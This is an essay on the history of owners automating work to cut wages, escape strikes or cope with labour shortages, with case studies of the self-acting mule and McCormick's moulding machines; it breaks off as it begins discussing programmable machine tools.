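# Replacing paid and striking workers with machines: the history of the owners' motive, and whether AI fits it

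## Why owners replace workers with machines

Since the Industrial Revolution, the change from hand work to powered machinery that began in eighteenth-century Britain, the owners of mills, farms, docks and offices have bought machines to do work they had paid people to do. Here, capital means machines, buildings and software, and the money that buys them, whose owner takes the return. Labour is work that people do for pay. Automation means having a machine do a task that a paid person did before. Augmentation means giving workers a tool that raises their output while they keep the task.

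The most obvious reason to replace workers with machines is that machines cost less. Owners have also said, often in public, that they wanted to be free of strikes or could not find workers at the wage they offered. Economists and historians have argued since the 1830s about how much each reason mattered, and the argument now extends to artificial intelligence. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) interprets AI as the latest stage of a long struggle between owners' drive to automate and workers' resistance.

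An example in Marx's *Capital Volume One* (1867) shows how an owner can use capital to do the work of labour. The owner of a carpet factory employs 100 men at £30 a year each, or £3,000 in total, and spends another £3,000 on raw material. The owner then dismisses 50 men and spends their £1,500 in wages on machinery that does their work. The business still ties up £6,000, but £4,500 of that is now in machinery and material and only £1,500 goes to wages. The example is a little rough, because the men cost £1,500 every year, while the machinery costs £1,500 once and lasts until it wears out. A fair comparison would use the machinery's yearly cost, which is its purchase price spread over its working life plus interest, power, repairs and the pay of whoever minds it.

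### The three motives

An owner with a wage motive automates because the machine costs less than the wages it saves. In *The Philosophy of the Manufacturers* (1835), Andrew Ure, a Glasgow professor and enthusiast for the factory system, cited a mill owner near Stockport who expected to save £50 a week by dispensing with nearly forty male spinners, each paid about 25 shillings. The owner would replace them with self-acting mules, which spun cotton with far less help from skilled men. The expected saving was all wages, since forty men at 25 shillings each come to £50.

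An owner with the control motive wants to be free of strikes, work rules or skilled workers' hold on production, even where the saving in wages is small. *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) collects cases from nineteenth-century England, including one in which the British government was a buyer of guns and had no profit to protect. Until the 1850s skilled craftsmen made every military firearm, and they struck or threatened to strike for substantially higher wages whenever the government needed many guns quickly. On the eve of the Crimean War in 1854 the supply almost broke down. The government sent a commission to the United States, bought gunmaking machinery in quantity and set it up at its Enfield arsenal to end its dependence on a small number of men.

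Under the scarcity motive, owners automate because they cannot find workers at the going wage. War and legislation can both cause such shortages. Robert Owen, a mill owner quoted by Rosenberg, believed that the "want of hands and materials" during the Napoleonic Wars had encouraged new inventions. According to Marx, British mine owners turned to machinery only after Parliament barred women and young children from the pits.

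In practice, the motives overlap. A sales agent for the McCormick reaper in the 1850s described the purpose of the work as placing the farmer "beyond the power of a set of drinking Harvest Hands". Wheat spoils if it stands too long, so for a few days a year the farmer badly needs hands, and they know it. This scarcity gives them bargaining power, the ability to win better terms because refusing to work would hurt the farmer. A farmer who bought a reaper to escape that power was motivated by control as well as scarcity.

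Many machines are introduced for reasons that have little to do with replacing workers. In the early 1890s, bicycle makers had a tool that shaped the outside of a wheel hub faster than their drills could bore the inside. They fixed the mismatch with a drill that carried oil to its own cutting edge. Rosenberg gives several such cases, in which one improvement exposed a bottleneck elsewhere and engineers then worked to remove it. Among the effects of better machinery, Ure put first the ability to make some goods that nobody could otherwise make. Pasquinelli lists speed, space, energy and materials among the reasons to automate, but considers labour the key one. Quality and scale are also reasons, and an owner who cites them may be telling the truth.

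### The decision rule

The wage and control motives fit into one sum. Let W be the yearly wage bill for some piece of work and M the yearly cost of a machine that could do it. Let p be the chance of a strike in a given year and S the cost of that strike to the owner. The owner automates if

M < W + p × S

Suppose wages cost 4.0 million a year and the machine costs 4.3 million a year. Based on wages alone, the machine is 0.3 million more expensive. But if there is also a 10% chance each year of a strike that would cost 5 million, the expected cost of strikes is 0.5 million a year. Keeping the workers then has an expected cost of 4.5 million a year, which makes the machine 0.2 million cheaper.

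The workers can still save their jobs by accepting 3.8 million, a 5% pay cut that leaves the owner nothing to gain by switching. Or they can keep their 4.0 million and give up the strike, perhaps by signing an agreement not to walk out. Reducing the yearly chance of a strike to below 6% would also be enough, because expected strike costs would then fall below 0.3 million and the machine would again cost more than keeping the workers. Either way, the machine changes the bargain without the owner installing it. The owner may not even need to intend to buy it, as long as the workers believe it is available at that price.

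The rule leaves out strikes by the few workers who still run the machine. If they had a 4% yearly chance of stopping it, at the same cost of 5 million, that would add 0.2 million to the machine's expected yearly cost and wipe out its advantage. A pay cut may also make workers more likely to strike, which would make the 3.8 million less safe for the owner than it looks. Owners also do not always weigh a strike at its expected cost. Rosenberg thought that the "great nuisance value of strikes" may have mattered more to nineteenth-century employers than wage rates, because they saw stoppages as an intolerable intrusion into decisions that were theirs to make. An employer who feels that way will pay more than 4.5 million to remove the risk.

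Concessions that would have kept a machine out will seldom get it removed once the owner has bought it. Suppose that 3.0 million of the machine's 4.3 million a year is the purchase price, spread over time, and that the owner can't resell it. Before the purchase, workers could keep the job by offering to do it for 3.8 million. Afterwards, the owner would save only the remaining 1.3 million by removing the machine, so the same workers, with the same strike risk, would have to offer to do the work for 0.8 million.

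### From Ure to Rosenberg: strikes and invention

Ure praised the mills and Marx wrote about them in anger three decades later, but they agreed to a surprising extent about what the owners were doing. Ure wrote that the more skilful a workman is, the more "self-willed and intractable" he tends to become, and that the manufacturer's main aim is to reduce his task to watching and nimbleness, which the young learn quickly. He held that the constant aim of every improvement in machinery is to do away with human labour or make it cheaper, by replacing men with women and children, and trained workers with ordinary labourers. When science enters the service of capital, he wrote, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". Marx quoted that line against him and called machinery the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes. He wrote that one could write a whole history of inventions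 made since 1830 to arm owners against revolts by their workers.

Marx also gave a rule for when owners adopt machines, though it leaves out strikes. A machine saves society labour whenever building it takes less labour than it replaces. But an owner will use it only if it costs less than the wages it replaces, and on Marx's theory wages represent only part of the labour that workers perform. Machines that would save a great deal of labour therefore go unused where wages are very low. Americans had invented a machine for breaking stones, but the English did not use it because their stone-breakers earned so little that the machine would have raised costs. For the same reason, women still sometimes hauled canal boats in place of horses.

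The economist John Hicks gave a milder version its modern form in 1932. In the passage that Rosenberg quotes, Hicks argues that a change in the relative prices of labour and capital itself prompts inventions that use less of whichever has become more expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the number of workers for some centuries, so labour had become relatively expensive and inventors had looked for ways to save it.

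W. E. G. Salter objected to this argument in 1960. A business wants to cut its total costs, he said, so even when wages rise, a pound saved on coal is worth as much as a pound saved on spinners. High wages are a good reason to pick the more mechanised of two existing methods, but not to search for new methods that save labour in particular. Salter's colleagues added that in a perfectly competitive market every input earns exactly what it adds to output, so no input is expensive relative to what it produces.

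Rosenberg accepted the logic but thought it missed how people search. A firm cannot search in every direction at once, so it looks where something has forced its attention. In nineteenth-century England, labour was the input most likely to disappear at the worst moment. Rosenberg called strikes a focusing device. The engineer William Fairbairn was busy building boilers in Manchester when his boilermakers stopped work. He "determined to do without them" and, with one of his employees, devised a riveting machine, which he patented in 1837. Two men and a boy using the machine fixed as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day.

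A saving that large would almost certainly have been worth pursuing without a strike. In the example of the 4.3 million machine, the strike tipped a close calculation, but here it prompted Fairbairn to look for the saving in the first place. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, believed that this was common, and that manufacturers could not be persuaded to adopt many of the best machines until strikes compelled them. The decision rule therefore fits an owner considering a machine with a known price, but not an inventor, who cannot know M before doing the work. Rosenberg himself warned that historical examples prove nothing on their own. *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) has since tested the idea that strikes prompt invention statistically, by comparing newspaper reports of strikes with patents.

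### Control, efficiency and the division of tasks

In *Origins and Functions of Hierarchy in Capitalist Production* (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin argued that the control motive also explains the factory itself. Before factories, merchants in the "putting-out" system delivered wool or cotton to families who processed it at home. Marglin wrote that merchants disliked how workers took part of any pay rise as leisure, and how they swapped good wool for bad, wetted it to add weight, or sold some of it. Parliament gave woollen workers 21 days to return finished work in 1749 and cut this to eight days in 1777, but magistrates could not police thousands of cottages. The factory solved the problem because workers could choose only whether to work there.

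Marglin's central claim is that factory discipline and the end of pilfering raised profits without raising efficiency. Economists call a method more efficient if it gets more output from the same inputs. Factory discipline got more output by getting more labour, and the end of pilfering only moved money from workers to owners. Owners then put their money into machines suited to factories. Nobody with capital had a reason to develop methods that left workers in control of the product, because those methods had no place for an owner. As evidence that workers did not simply prefer the factory, Marglin pointed to the roughly 250,000 cotton weavers who kept working in their cottages well into the nineteenth century, despite miserable pay.

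David Landes, a historian of technology, replied in 1986 that this misread the history. If bosses contributed nothing, he asked, why did workers not hire the machines and the expertise and keep the profit? He argued that specialisation and powered machinery lowered costs. Cottage labour was hard to undercut by supervision alone, and factories spread when engines and machines made them cheaper than cottages. The two sides can agree on nearly every fact about who gained, but they disagree about whether an hour of labour produced more in the factory than outside it. In a factory with a steam engine, it is difficult to separate the engine's effect on output from the overseer's.

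Some evidence fits neither of them well. Huberman (1991), in *Industrial Relations and the Industrial Revolution*, used the record books of M'Connel and Kennedy, a leading Manchester cotton-spinning firm, for 1810 to 1840. The firm had its workers under one roof but still struggled to get more effort out of them. The spinners controlled how the work was organised and would not raise output without a share of the gain. The firm had to accept stable piece rates, which a printed list fixed in 1829. If bringing workers into a factory and supervising them did not give an owner control, an owner who wanted it had one more reason to consider machinery.

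Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) is the main twentieth-century statement of the control argument. In Pasquinelli's summary, Braverman describes "scientific management", the programme of the American engineer Frederick Taylor, as a sequence of three steps. Managers first collect the knowledge that workers carry in their heads. They then move all planning into an office, so that the people who carry out the work no longer design it. Finally, they use their monopoly of that knowledge to direct each step of the work. Braverman combined this with an observation by Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating machines, that an owner who splits a job into parts can pay for only the skill each part needs. A craftsman who does the whole job must have the skill that the hardest part demands, and charges for it. The result of splitting jobs this way is deskilling, the redesign of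 a job so that less trained, cheaper and more replaceable people can do it. Deskilling lowers W. It also lowers p and S, because strikers whom the owner can replace quickly can do little harm. A job made of simple repeated steps is also easier to give to a machine later.

These writers were chiefly concerned with the workplace where the machine arrives. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in work published in 2019, ask what happens to the demand for labour across the economy. They treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call displacement. If the machine is much cheaper, prices fall, people buy more, and employers need more workers for the tasks people still do. Technology also creates new tasks, and employers hire people for the ones they do better than machines, which is called reinstatement. Reinstatement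 would fail under general substitution, in which machines can do every paid job at competitive cost. Marx had conceded part of this, allowing that cheap machine-made cloth could create work in the trades that supplied cotton, coal and machinery, though rarely for the workers the machines had replaced.

In the task framework, a machine bought to control workers can be the kind of technology that Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about most. They call these technologies "so-so" because they are just good enough for owners to adopt but raise productivity so little that almost nothing offsets the displacement of workers. The 4.3 million machine fits this description, since it costs more than the wages it replaces and society gets only fewer interrupted weeks in return.

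### Four tests of motive

Owners rarely write down why they bought a machine, and those who do may not be candid. Four kinds of evidence help identify their motives, but each can mislead.

The timing of an order gives some evidence of the owner's motive. If an owner orders a machine during or just after a strike, as Fairbairn did, the control motive is more likely. If the order follows a rise in wages or the loss of a source of workers, the wage or scarcity motive is more likely. But timing can mislead, because machines take years to develop and spread. Aurich and Dittmar note that the gap between a patent and its use was typically long and variable, and that the machine sometimes came first and caused the strike.

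When a machine clearly saves more in wages than it costs, as at Stockport, the savings are enough to explain why the owner bought it, although the owner may also have wanted more control over workers. When a machine costs more than the wages it saves, the owner must have had another reason to buy it, which could include the risk of strikes, quality or speed. This comparison has to use the cost the owner expected at the time, which may be far from what the machine turned out to cost.

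Nasmyth told a government commission on trade unions that after the long engineers' strike of 1851 he had brought in self-acting tools, cut his workforce of 1,500 by half and increased his profits. Such testimony is direct evidence of owners' motives, but a manufacturer who publicly blames machines on strikes is also warning other workers not to strike. Ure gave that warning at length, and Marx pointed out that Ure had contradicted it a few pages earlier by writing that the factory system would have developed even faster without the workers' disruptions. Private letters and board minutes are therefore more reliable than speeches.

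**Rejected alternatives.** This test follows from Marglin's argument. If an owner could choose between two machines of similar cost and quality, and chose the one that took control away from skilled workers rather than the one that left it with them, wages cannot explain the choice. By contrast, the English employers who turned down the American stone-breaker did so because labour was cheap. This test is the hardest to apply because it requires evidence that the alternative existed and what it cost, and designs that nobody paid to develop have left few records.

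## The Manchester spinners and the self-acting mule

The self-acting mule for spinning cotton is the best-known case of a strike leading to a machine. Mill owners in the towns around Manchester asked for it during a strike in 1824, and the engineer Richard Roberts patented it the next year. Several writers recorded what the owners wanted, though most took the owners' side. But the spinners whom the owners hoped to replace were still working in the mills, and still had a union, at the end of the century.

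### The hand mule and the men who ran it

Samuel Crompton's spinning mule of about 1779 spun thread in a repeating cycle. Rollers let out loosely twisted cotton while a wheeled carriage of spindles moved away from the rollers, stretching the cotton and twisting it into thread. When the carriage reached the end of its run, the spindles briefly turned backwards to free the thread coiled round their tips, which was called backing off. The carriage then ran back in while the spindles wound the new thread into a cone-shaped package called a cop.

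By the 1820s steam or water power drove the carriage's outward run and the twisting. The spinner still backed off and wound on by hand, turning the spindles with a wheel, guiding the threads with a wire and pushing the carriage back in. Winding was the hard part. A bare spindle is thin and needs many turns to take up a length of thread, while the thick part of a cop needs few, so the spinner had to keep changing the speed of hundreds of spindles at once without snapping the threads or letting them go slack. The engine could not set the pace, because the next stretch could not begin until the spinner had brought the carriage in.

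According to *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022), a spinner in the early 1830s typically ran a pair of mules with about 300 spindles each. Two children, called piecers, joined broken threads, and another child sometimes helped to clean. The mill paid the spinner for output, and the spinner employed and paid the children. A Manchester newspaper reported a rate of 42 pence per thousand hanks of medium yarn (a hank is 840 yards) in 1830. At about 10,000 hanks a week, that came to 35 shillings, of which the spinner kept about 26.

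Nearly all these spinners were men, although women had done most spinning before the mule. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (2024) uses the records of an early mule owner, Samuel Oldknow, to argue that men took over mainly because the larger hand mules required strength to work, and that they did so before the mule moved into factories.

A few spinners could stop a whole mill, since the piecers, cleaners and other workers had nothing to do without them. The spinners tended to strike when trade was brisk and a stoppage cost the owners most. So S, the cost of a strike in the decision rule, was very large for the number of people striking.

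The spinners had organised long before it was legal. A court jailed members of a Stockport spinners' society in 1802, and a wave of textile strikes in 1818 and 1819 ended when the authorities jailed the union leaders. Parliament legalised unions in 1824. Francis Place, the reformer behind the bill, thought that persecution held the unions together and that they would now "fall to pieces", but Aurich and Dittmar recount that strikes surged. Parliament passed a stricter law in 1825, which left unions legal but kept the ban on picketing.

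### Roberts's machine

Ure placed the strike in Hyde, Stalybridge and nearby factory towns, where mills spun coarse yarn for calico and other heavy cloth. *Richard Roberts by Samuel Smiles*, a short Victorian biography, gives the fullest account of what followed. A Stalybridge mill owner named Ashton asked several mechanics to make the mule run in and out by itself, and all of them said it was impossible. He and two other owners then went to Roberts, who said he knew nothing about cotton spinning. They tried again during the strike, without success. On a third visit they appealed to Roberts's partner, Thomas Sharp, who had the money in the firm. Roberts had been thinking about the problem since the first visit, and after four months' close work he had a machine. He patented it in March 1825, according to Science Museum Group's *Roberts, Richard 1789*.

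The idea of a self-acting mule was old. Smiles named William Strutt of Derby and a manager at the New Lanark mills among those who had built versions that never came into practical use. Maurice de Jongh of Warrington patented another on the same day that Roberts patented his, and Roberts's firm later bought de Jongh's rights.

Earlier inventors had already made the drawing and twisting largely automatic. Roberts automated the rest of the cycle. When the carriage reached the end of its run, his gearing:

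- reversed the spindles to back off the coiled thread
- moved the guide wire into place
- drew the carriage in by power
- turned the spindles at a rate that changed as the cop filled, so that the thread stayed at an even tension
- reset everything for the next stretch

People still had to join broken threads, clean, take off full cops and, as it turned out, adjust the machine.

Nearly all of the new mechanism was in the headstock, the gearing that drives the rest of the mule. Roberts's 1825 machine failed commercially, although a Manchester newspaper, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Richard Roberts*, had reported complete success in a trial on 120 spindles that year. The newspaper also said that the new headstock would cost little more than an ordinary one and that a mill could fit it to its old mules. Roberts patented an improved machine in 1830, after his firm had spent £12,000 on development.

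Ure describes a looser arrangement between the owners and Roberts than Aurich and Dittmar do, who write that the owners hired him. In Ure's account, the owners promised "the most liberal encouragement" in adopting the machine, and Roberts's partners put up the money. Roberts's firm therefore carried the risk of a machine that the owners wanted to use against strikes. By 1839 the firm had recovered only £7,000 in profits and successfully petitioned for a longer patent.

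### What the owners wanted

The timing points to the control motive. The owners went to Roberts repeatedly during the strike. A writer of 1836, whom Aurich and Dittmar quote, said that inventors had been working on mechanised spinning for 24 years, but most eagerly when manufacturers faced a strike or the threat of one. This is close to Rosenberg's view of strikes as a focusing device. Owners had wanted a self-acting mule for years, and the strike made some of them press a capable engineer until he agreed.

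Aurich and Dittmar plot the weekly wages of factory spinners from 1804 to 1844, using figures that the statistician George Wood published in 1910, and find no increase before the self-actor was invented. Afterwards the machine brought in lower-paid jobs, and the pay of men on hand mules fell. A jump in wages therefore cannot have set off the search for the machine, but owners could still have had a wage motive, because spinners were expensive and yarn was getting cheaper. Ure put the fall in yarn prices at 50 or 60 per cent for some kinds, and Huberman points to employers who testified in 1833 that wage cuts had not kept up with the fall in their margins. Level pay can reduce an owner's profits when prices are falling, unless each worker's output rises fast enough to make up for it.

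The saving in wages seems to have been real but moderate. Ure described a Stockport mill where six youths at 14 shillings a week and two young boys ran three pairs of self-actors. Maw and colleagues' figures imply that the spinners and helpers on three pairs of hand mules cost about 105 shillings a week. The youths cost 84 shillings, and if the boys earned about 4 shillings each, the total was 92, a saving of roughly an eighth. The comparison is rough, since the mills may have differed in their yarn and the size of their mules. Ure also put the self-actor's output at four hanks per spindle per day, while Maw and colleagues estimate three for hand mules on medium yarn. If he was right, and the difference was not just due to coarser yarn, the saving per pound of yarn was larger. *Reassessing Productivity and Technological Change in British Cotton Spinning*, which draws on the accounts of fourteen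 firms, also finds that the self-actor raised productivity, mostly on coarser yarns. An owner in the 1830s could therefore have bought one for the savings alone, regardless of strikes, but in 1824 nobody knew how much the machine would save or whether it would work.

Ure wrote that the owners turned to Roberts to "emancipate the trade from galling slavery and impending ruin". They feared losing their business to France, Belgium and the United States. But Ure was writing ten years after the event, treated the strikes as wanton attacks on employers, and meant the story as a warning to unions. A reviewer in The Spectator in July 1835 accepted that he knew a lot about manufactures but doubted that he could make sense of it. At least one of his claims is wrong. He wrote that news of the machine spread dismay through the spinners' union and destroyed it while the invention was still in its infancy,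 but in 1829 the fine spinners of Manchester were organised well enough to fight a dispute with an association of twenty firms.

Smiles and the engineers' obituary of Roberts, reprinted by Grace's Guide, give the same motive as Ure, but all three may be repeating a story from Roberts's firm, which had mules to sell to owners worried about strikes. Roberts helped with the memoirs in Smiles's *Industrial Biography*, and Ure had a complete set of drawings of the machine and knew what Roberts's partners had spent. The story is still believable because the dates support it, but we have Ashton's reasons only second-hand.

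The owners had two alternatives to the self-actor, the throstle and a longer hand mule. The throstle spun continuously and one girl could mind it, but it mainly made hard-twisted yarn and was poorly suited to the softer yarn used for weft. Ure reported that owners of fine-spinning mills, unable to cut wages as far as they wanted, had lengthened their mules until one spinner handled 1,500 to 2,000 spindles and replaced one or two others. The remaining spinners earned as much as before or more, and the owner could get rid of "restive" men and become "once more master of his mill". The longer mule gave an owner some control but still needed a skilled man at every pair of mules. If it would have served the coarse-spinning mills as cheaply as the self-actor, their owners' preference for the self-actor would be good evidence that they wanted more control. Ure gave no costs that would allow this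 comparison.

Later buyers had other reasons, including a shortage of labour. In 1836, twelve years after a strike had prompted the invention, a Preston newspaper reported that local owners were thinking of converting their mules to self-acting ones because the latest Factory Act restricted the employment of children. They hoped to hire adults, such as hand-weavers, as piecers and attendants.

### Why the spinners kept their place

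Ure counted just over sixty mills running self-actors at the end of 1834, with 300,000 to 400,000 spindles in total. Contemporary estimates collected by Maw and colleagues put the industry's mule spindles at 4.2 million in 1811 and 13 million in 1845, so self-actors had well under a tenth of them in 1834.

The early self-actor was also no threat to the best-paid spinners. Spinners grade yarn by its count, the number of hanks that weigh a pound, and a higher count means finer yarn. Ure's self-actors spun counts from 16 to 40. M'Connel and Kennedy, the large Manchester firm whose records Huberman studied, spun an average count of 115 in 1825 and 150 in 1838. In Manchester's fine mills the spinners stayed on hand mules and bargained over the printed price list of 1829. Small firms at first resisted the list because they could not pay its rates and still compete with larger firms that had longer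 mules. The large firms had imposed it on everyone by the early 1830s, which suggests that they, like the spinners, stood to gain from a fixed price for labour.

The self-actor did spread in the coarse mills, but Ure had wrongly predicted that it would replace most of the men and leave youths and children in charge. Instead, a man called a minder ran each pair of self-actors with the help of piecers, much as the hand spinner had done. The minders had a strong union, negotiated lists of piece rates, and kept a wide gap in pay between themselves and their helpers. Wage comparisons in Lazonick (1981), *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique*, imply that in the 1890s an Oldham minder earned about twice as much as a "big piecer", the senior assistant, who was often a grown man able to do the minder's job.

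Strength cannot explain this, because the engine now pushed the carriage. William Lazonick's explanation in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979) is that, although the self-actor had removed much of the old manual skill, employers still needed someone to recruit the piecers, train them and keep them working. The minder did this at no extra charge, because his earnings depended on how much the team produced. Replacing him would have meant hiring more overseers, and Huberman notes that overseers were scarce and their real wages were rising. Lancashire also had many competing firms, and few could afford a long stoppage to reorganise the work. By the time employers and discontented piecers tried to break up the system, the union was strong enough to defeat them.

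Mary Freifeld disagreed in *Technological Change and the 'Self-Acting' Mule* (1986). She argued that the machine was never as automatic as its name suggested. The minder still had to correct the winding as the cop grew and keep the mechanism in tune, which took years to learn. The work stayed with men because they had this skill and because, in Huberman's summary, one generation of women had failed to pass the skill of mule spinning on to the next.

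The two accounts disagree about whether a mill could have run self-actors without experienced men. The Stockport youths on 14 shillings are evidence that it could, at least on coarse yarn, though Ure presumably chose a mill that showed the machine at its best. A survey that Huberman cites supports Lazonick's point about supervision. It found that 48 per cent of spinners at nineteen fine-spinning firms punished their piecers, so these men were doing a foreman's job before they worked with self-actors. But supervision alone does not explain why employers kept paying spinners twice as much as a big piecer who knew the machine, so Lazonick's explanation also depends on the union. Skill probably mattered more on finer yarn, where a winding fault broke more threads.

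The minders also kept their position for so long partly because mills kept using mules. The later ring frame spun continuously and needed less skill. Leunig, in *New Answers To Old Questions*, finds that Lancashire was slow to adopt it mainly because its mills made so much fine yarn and exported so much yarn, and mules suited both.

### Calico printers and wool combers

Tine Bruland's *Industrial Conflict as a Source of Technical Innovation* (1982) traced the mule and two other textile machines to disputes with skilled workers. In calico printing, journeymen who stamped patterns onto cloth with hand-held blocks had limited the number of apprentices and dictated hours and wages. Ure wrote that employers escaped this control with machines that printed four or five colours from rollers, at a mile of cloth an hour. Wool combers straightened long wool by hand with heated combs. Bradford's combers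 and weavers struck for 23 weeks in 1825 and lost, according to *Textiles and Society in Bradford and Lawrence, USA, 1880-1920*. After another strike in 1833, the factory commissioner Edward Tufnell declared that the strike had caused the invention of a combing machine that "wholly superseded" the men.

Tufnell, who was writing against trade unions, was about twenty years early about the end of hand combing. Thousands of hand combers were still working in Bradford in the 1840s, and combing machines did not end the trade until the 1850s. Even so, the block printers and hand combers fared much worse than the mule spinners. Roller printing took most of the block printers' work, and hand combing disappeared. The combing machine did the comber's whole task, and he had no assistants for a factory owner to worry about supervising. The self-acting mule took over the hardest part of the spinner's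 work but left him in charge of the piecers.

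## Moulding machines at McCormick and programmed machine tools at General Electric

Mill owners could have bought self-acting mules for the savings alone, so the mule is weak evidence of how much an owner would pay for control. A machine that an owner bought even though it cost more than the wages it saved would be better evidence. Historians have proposed two American examples. The McCormick company put moulding machines into its Chicago foundry in 1885, soon after it lost a strike. After the Second World War, American manufacturers automated their machine tools in a way that took decisions away from machinists, although General Electric had built a system that left more of those decisions on the shop floor.

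### The moulders' hold on the reaper works

McCormick's agents sold the reaper to farmers as a way to stop depending on harvest hands, but the company itself depended on skilled moulders to cast its iron parts. The economist Luis Toharia describes their work in *Extracción de trabajo y cambio técnico* (1984), which draws on the company's archive. A moulder received a pattern of the part in two halves. He packed moulding sand around each half in a box, removed the pattern, repaired any damage to the sand and joined the boxes, leaving a hollow in the shape of the part. Molten iron flowed in through a channel. When it had cooled, workers broke the mould open, cleaned the casting and filed off the surplus metal. Most of the skill lay in packing the sand to the right firmness and removing the pattern without damaging the mould.

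In 1880 a new superintendent from New England, who had worked in arms making, reorganised all of the McCormick works except the foundry. He introduced gauges and templates to make parts uniform, set up a tool room that designed the special machinery, and put many more workers on piece rates. In the foundry, the moulders did almost every step of the casting themselves, and their union forbade any of them to have more than one helper. As early as 1867 one of the McCormick brothers had complained that the union completely controlled the shop.

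The moulders used this position when the company was busy. In April 1881, when trade was booming, they threatened to strike for a 15 per cent rise in piece rates and 25 cents more a day. The company agreed before the deadline (Biggs, 2002, *Strikes as Sequences of Interaction*). In December 1884, after a year of record profits, the new president, Cyrus McCormick Jr., cut day wages by 10 per cent and piece rates by 15 per cent. The moulders waited until March, when production reached its seasonal peak, and walked out.

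The anarchist editor Albert Parsons printed the strikers' side in *Victory in the McCormicks Strike* (1885). They told him that moulders had averaged about $18 a week, while day labourers in the foundry got $1.25 a day, and that the company had broken a promise to restore the old rates on 1 March. After a week the company brought in non-union moulders, and dissatisfaction spread through the works. In April McCormick gave in. Toharia found that output for the season fell by 11 per cent and profits by half.

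In March 1885 McCormick wrote to the Indianapolis maker of a moulding machine driven by compressed air. The company asked what the machines cost and whether they needed experienced men to run them, and explained that it was having trouble with some of its moulders. A month later its managers had seen the machines and agreed to buy them for the next season.

This letter is better evidence of motive than anything the mill owners of 1824 left, because the company wrote it privately, during the dispute, to a supplier it had no reason to impress. The company also had no shortage of castings that would explain the purchase. According to Toharia, the foundry had kept up without serious trouble while the factory's output more than doubled in the early 1880s.

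### Winner's version and the company's accounts

Most people who know about these machines learned of them from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), in which the political theorist Langdon Winner used them as an example of a technical change that settles a political dispute. Winner relied on Robert Ozanne's 1967 history of labour relations at the company. In Winner's account, McCormick spent about $500,000 on largely untested machines to "weed out the bad element among the men". Unskilled workers ran the machines and produced worse castings at a higher cost than the moulders had. The company abandoned the machines after three years, but by then they had served their purpose of destroying the union.

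Winner was right about the motive but wrong about the cost of the machines, which he put at half a million dollars. Ozanne had taken that figure from an unpublished company history. Toharia found from the treasurer's monthly reports to the board that the company spent about $70,000 on moulding machines between September 1885 and March 1886. Biggs gives $75,000. The purchase was still the company's largest outlay on machinery since 1879, and probably the largest it had ever made.

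With the cost corrected from $500,000 to $70,000, a manager in 1885 could have expected the machines to save money as well as get rid of the union. At $18 a week a moulder earned about $940 in a full year, so $500,000 would have paid more than 530 moulders for a year, when the whole company had employed only about 480 people in 1881. No saving in wages could have justified that. But $70,000 would have paid only about 75 moulders. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that McCormick had expected to replace 30 of them with labourers at $7.50 a week. It would have saved about $16,000 a year, and the machines would have paid for themselves in a little over four years, before power and repairs. Even if the machines later lost money, that would not mean that McCormick had knowingly paid extra for control.

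Biggs, who draws on Ozanne and on Toharia's earlier research, writes that the machines replaced only one of the moulders' tasks. The claim that unskilled men took over the foundry is therefore also too strong, although the company's question about experienced men shows that it hoped for this.

The evidence that the machines worked badly comes partly from the union. Its journal reported in March 1886 that manufacturers of farm machinery had watched a trial in Indianapolis the previous August, and that everyone except McCormick's superintendent and foundry foreman thought the machine would never succeed. The union had good reason to disparage the machines, but the company's behaviour supports the report. In February 1886 McCormick was still employing union moulders, had hired five non-union ones, and was arguing about how many helpers a moulder could have, which would hardly have mattered if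 the machines had replaced the moulders. The report appeared only about six months after the machines arrived, so it cannot show that they stayed for three years. If they did, they were probably of some use, at least on simpler parts.

Early moulding machines often failed. Thomas Kennedy, a foundry worker who started in about 1884, recalled in *Banishing Skill from the Foundry* (1911) that nearly every specialised foundry had a story about a machine that had not worked, and that some still lay rusting in the yard. One moulder raced a machine and won. Kennedy wrote that the owner still gained, because the moulder had shown how fast a man could work and the owner made that the new pace.

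McCormick's machines may have helped the company in a similarly indirect way, but they did not destroy the union on their own. When the moulders' representatives came to see McCormick in February 1886, he raised wages at once. He refused to stop hiring non-union men or to give up the right to let moulders take several helpers. Using helpers would have let him employ fewer moulders, each doing only the skilled parts of the job, without any machine. The moulders voted to strike, with the support of the rest of the works, but the company locked everyone out before the strike began. In early May police killed two workers outside the factory. Someone threw a bomb at the police during the protest meeting in Haymarket Square the next day, and the authorities arrested anarchists across the city. Parsons gave himself up when the trial opened in June, and Illinois hanged him in 1887. Biggs counts McCormick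 among the employers who defeated their workers completely and made strikers renounce their unions before taking them back.

In Biggs's explanation, an employer has time to concede, build up stocks or buy machinery, and take the concession back a few months later, while workers usually have to resist at once or not at all. McCormick's surrender in April 1885 gave the company a summer to prepare, and the machines were part of that preparation. The moulders thought the machines would fail and saw them as the company's excuse to attack the union, so the machines did not work as the threat in the decision rule, where workers lower their demands because they believe a machine could replace them.

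Toharia rejects the choice between control and efficiency that Marglin's argument seemed to pose, so he does not think the case proves control mattered more. He writes output as Y = F(K, L), where K is capital and L is the work people actually do. An employer can buy only P, people's time and ability to work, and gets L = e × P, where e depends on supervision, pay and the workers' willingness. A better machine can raise output by improving F or by raising e. During a foundry strike, e was zero for the moulders, and it soon fell for everyone who needed castings. Toharia argues that owners therefore put a secure e ahead of a better F. On this view, McCormick was buying efficiency that came from having workers who could not stop the factory.

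### Recording a machinist or writing a program

Machine tools are powered machines, such as lathes and milling machines, that cut metal parts to shape. In the 1940s a skilled machinist read the drawing of a part, decided the order of the cuts, set the speeds and guided the tool. Manufacturers who needed huge numbers of one part could already automate the work by building a machine that made only that part. This was too expensive for a batch of a few hundred, so they needed a general-purpose machine that could make different parts when given different instructions.

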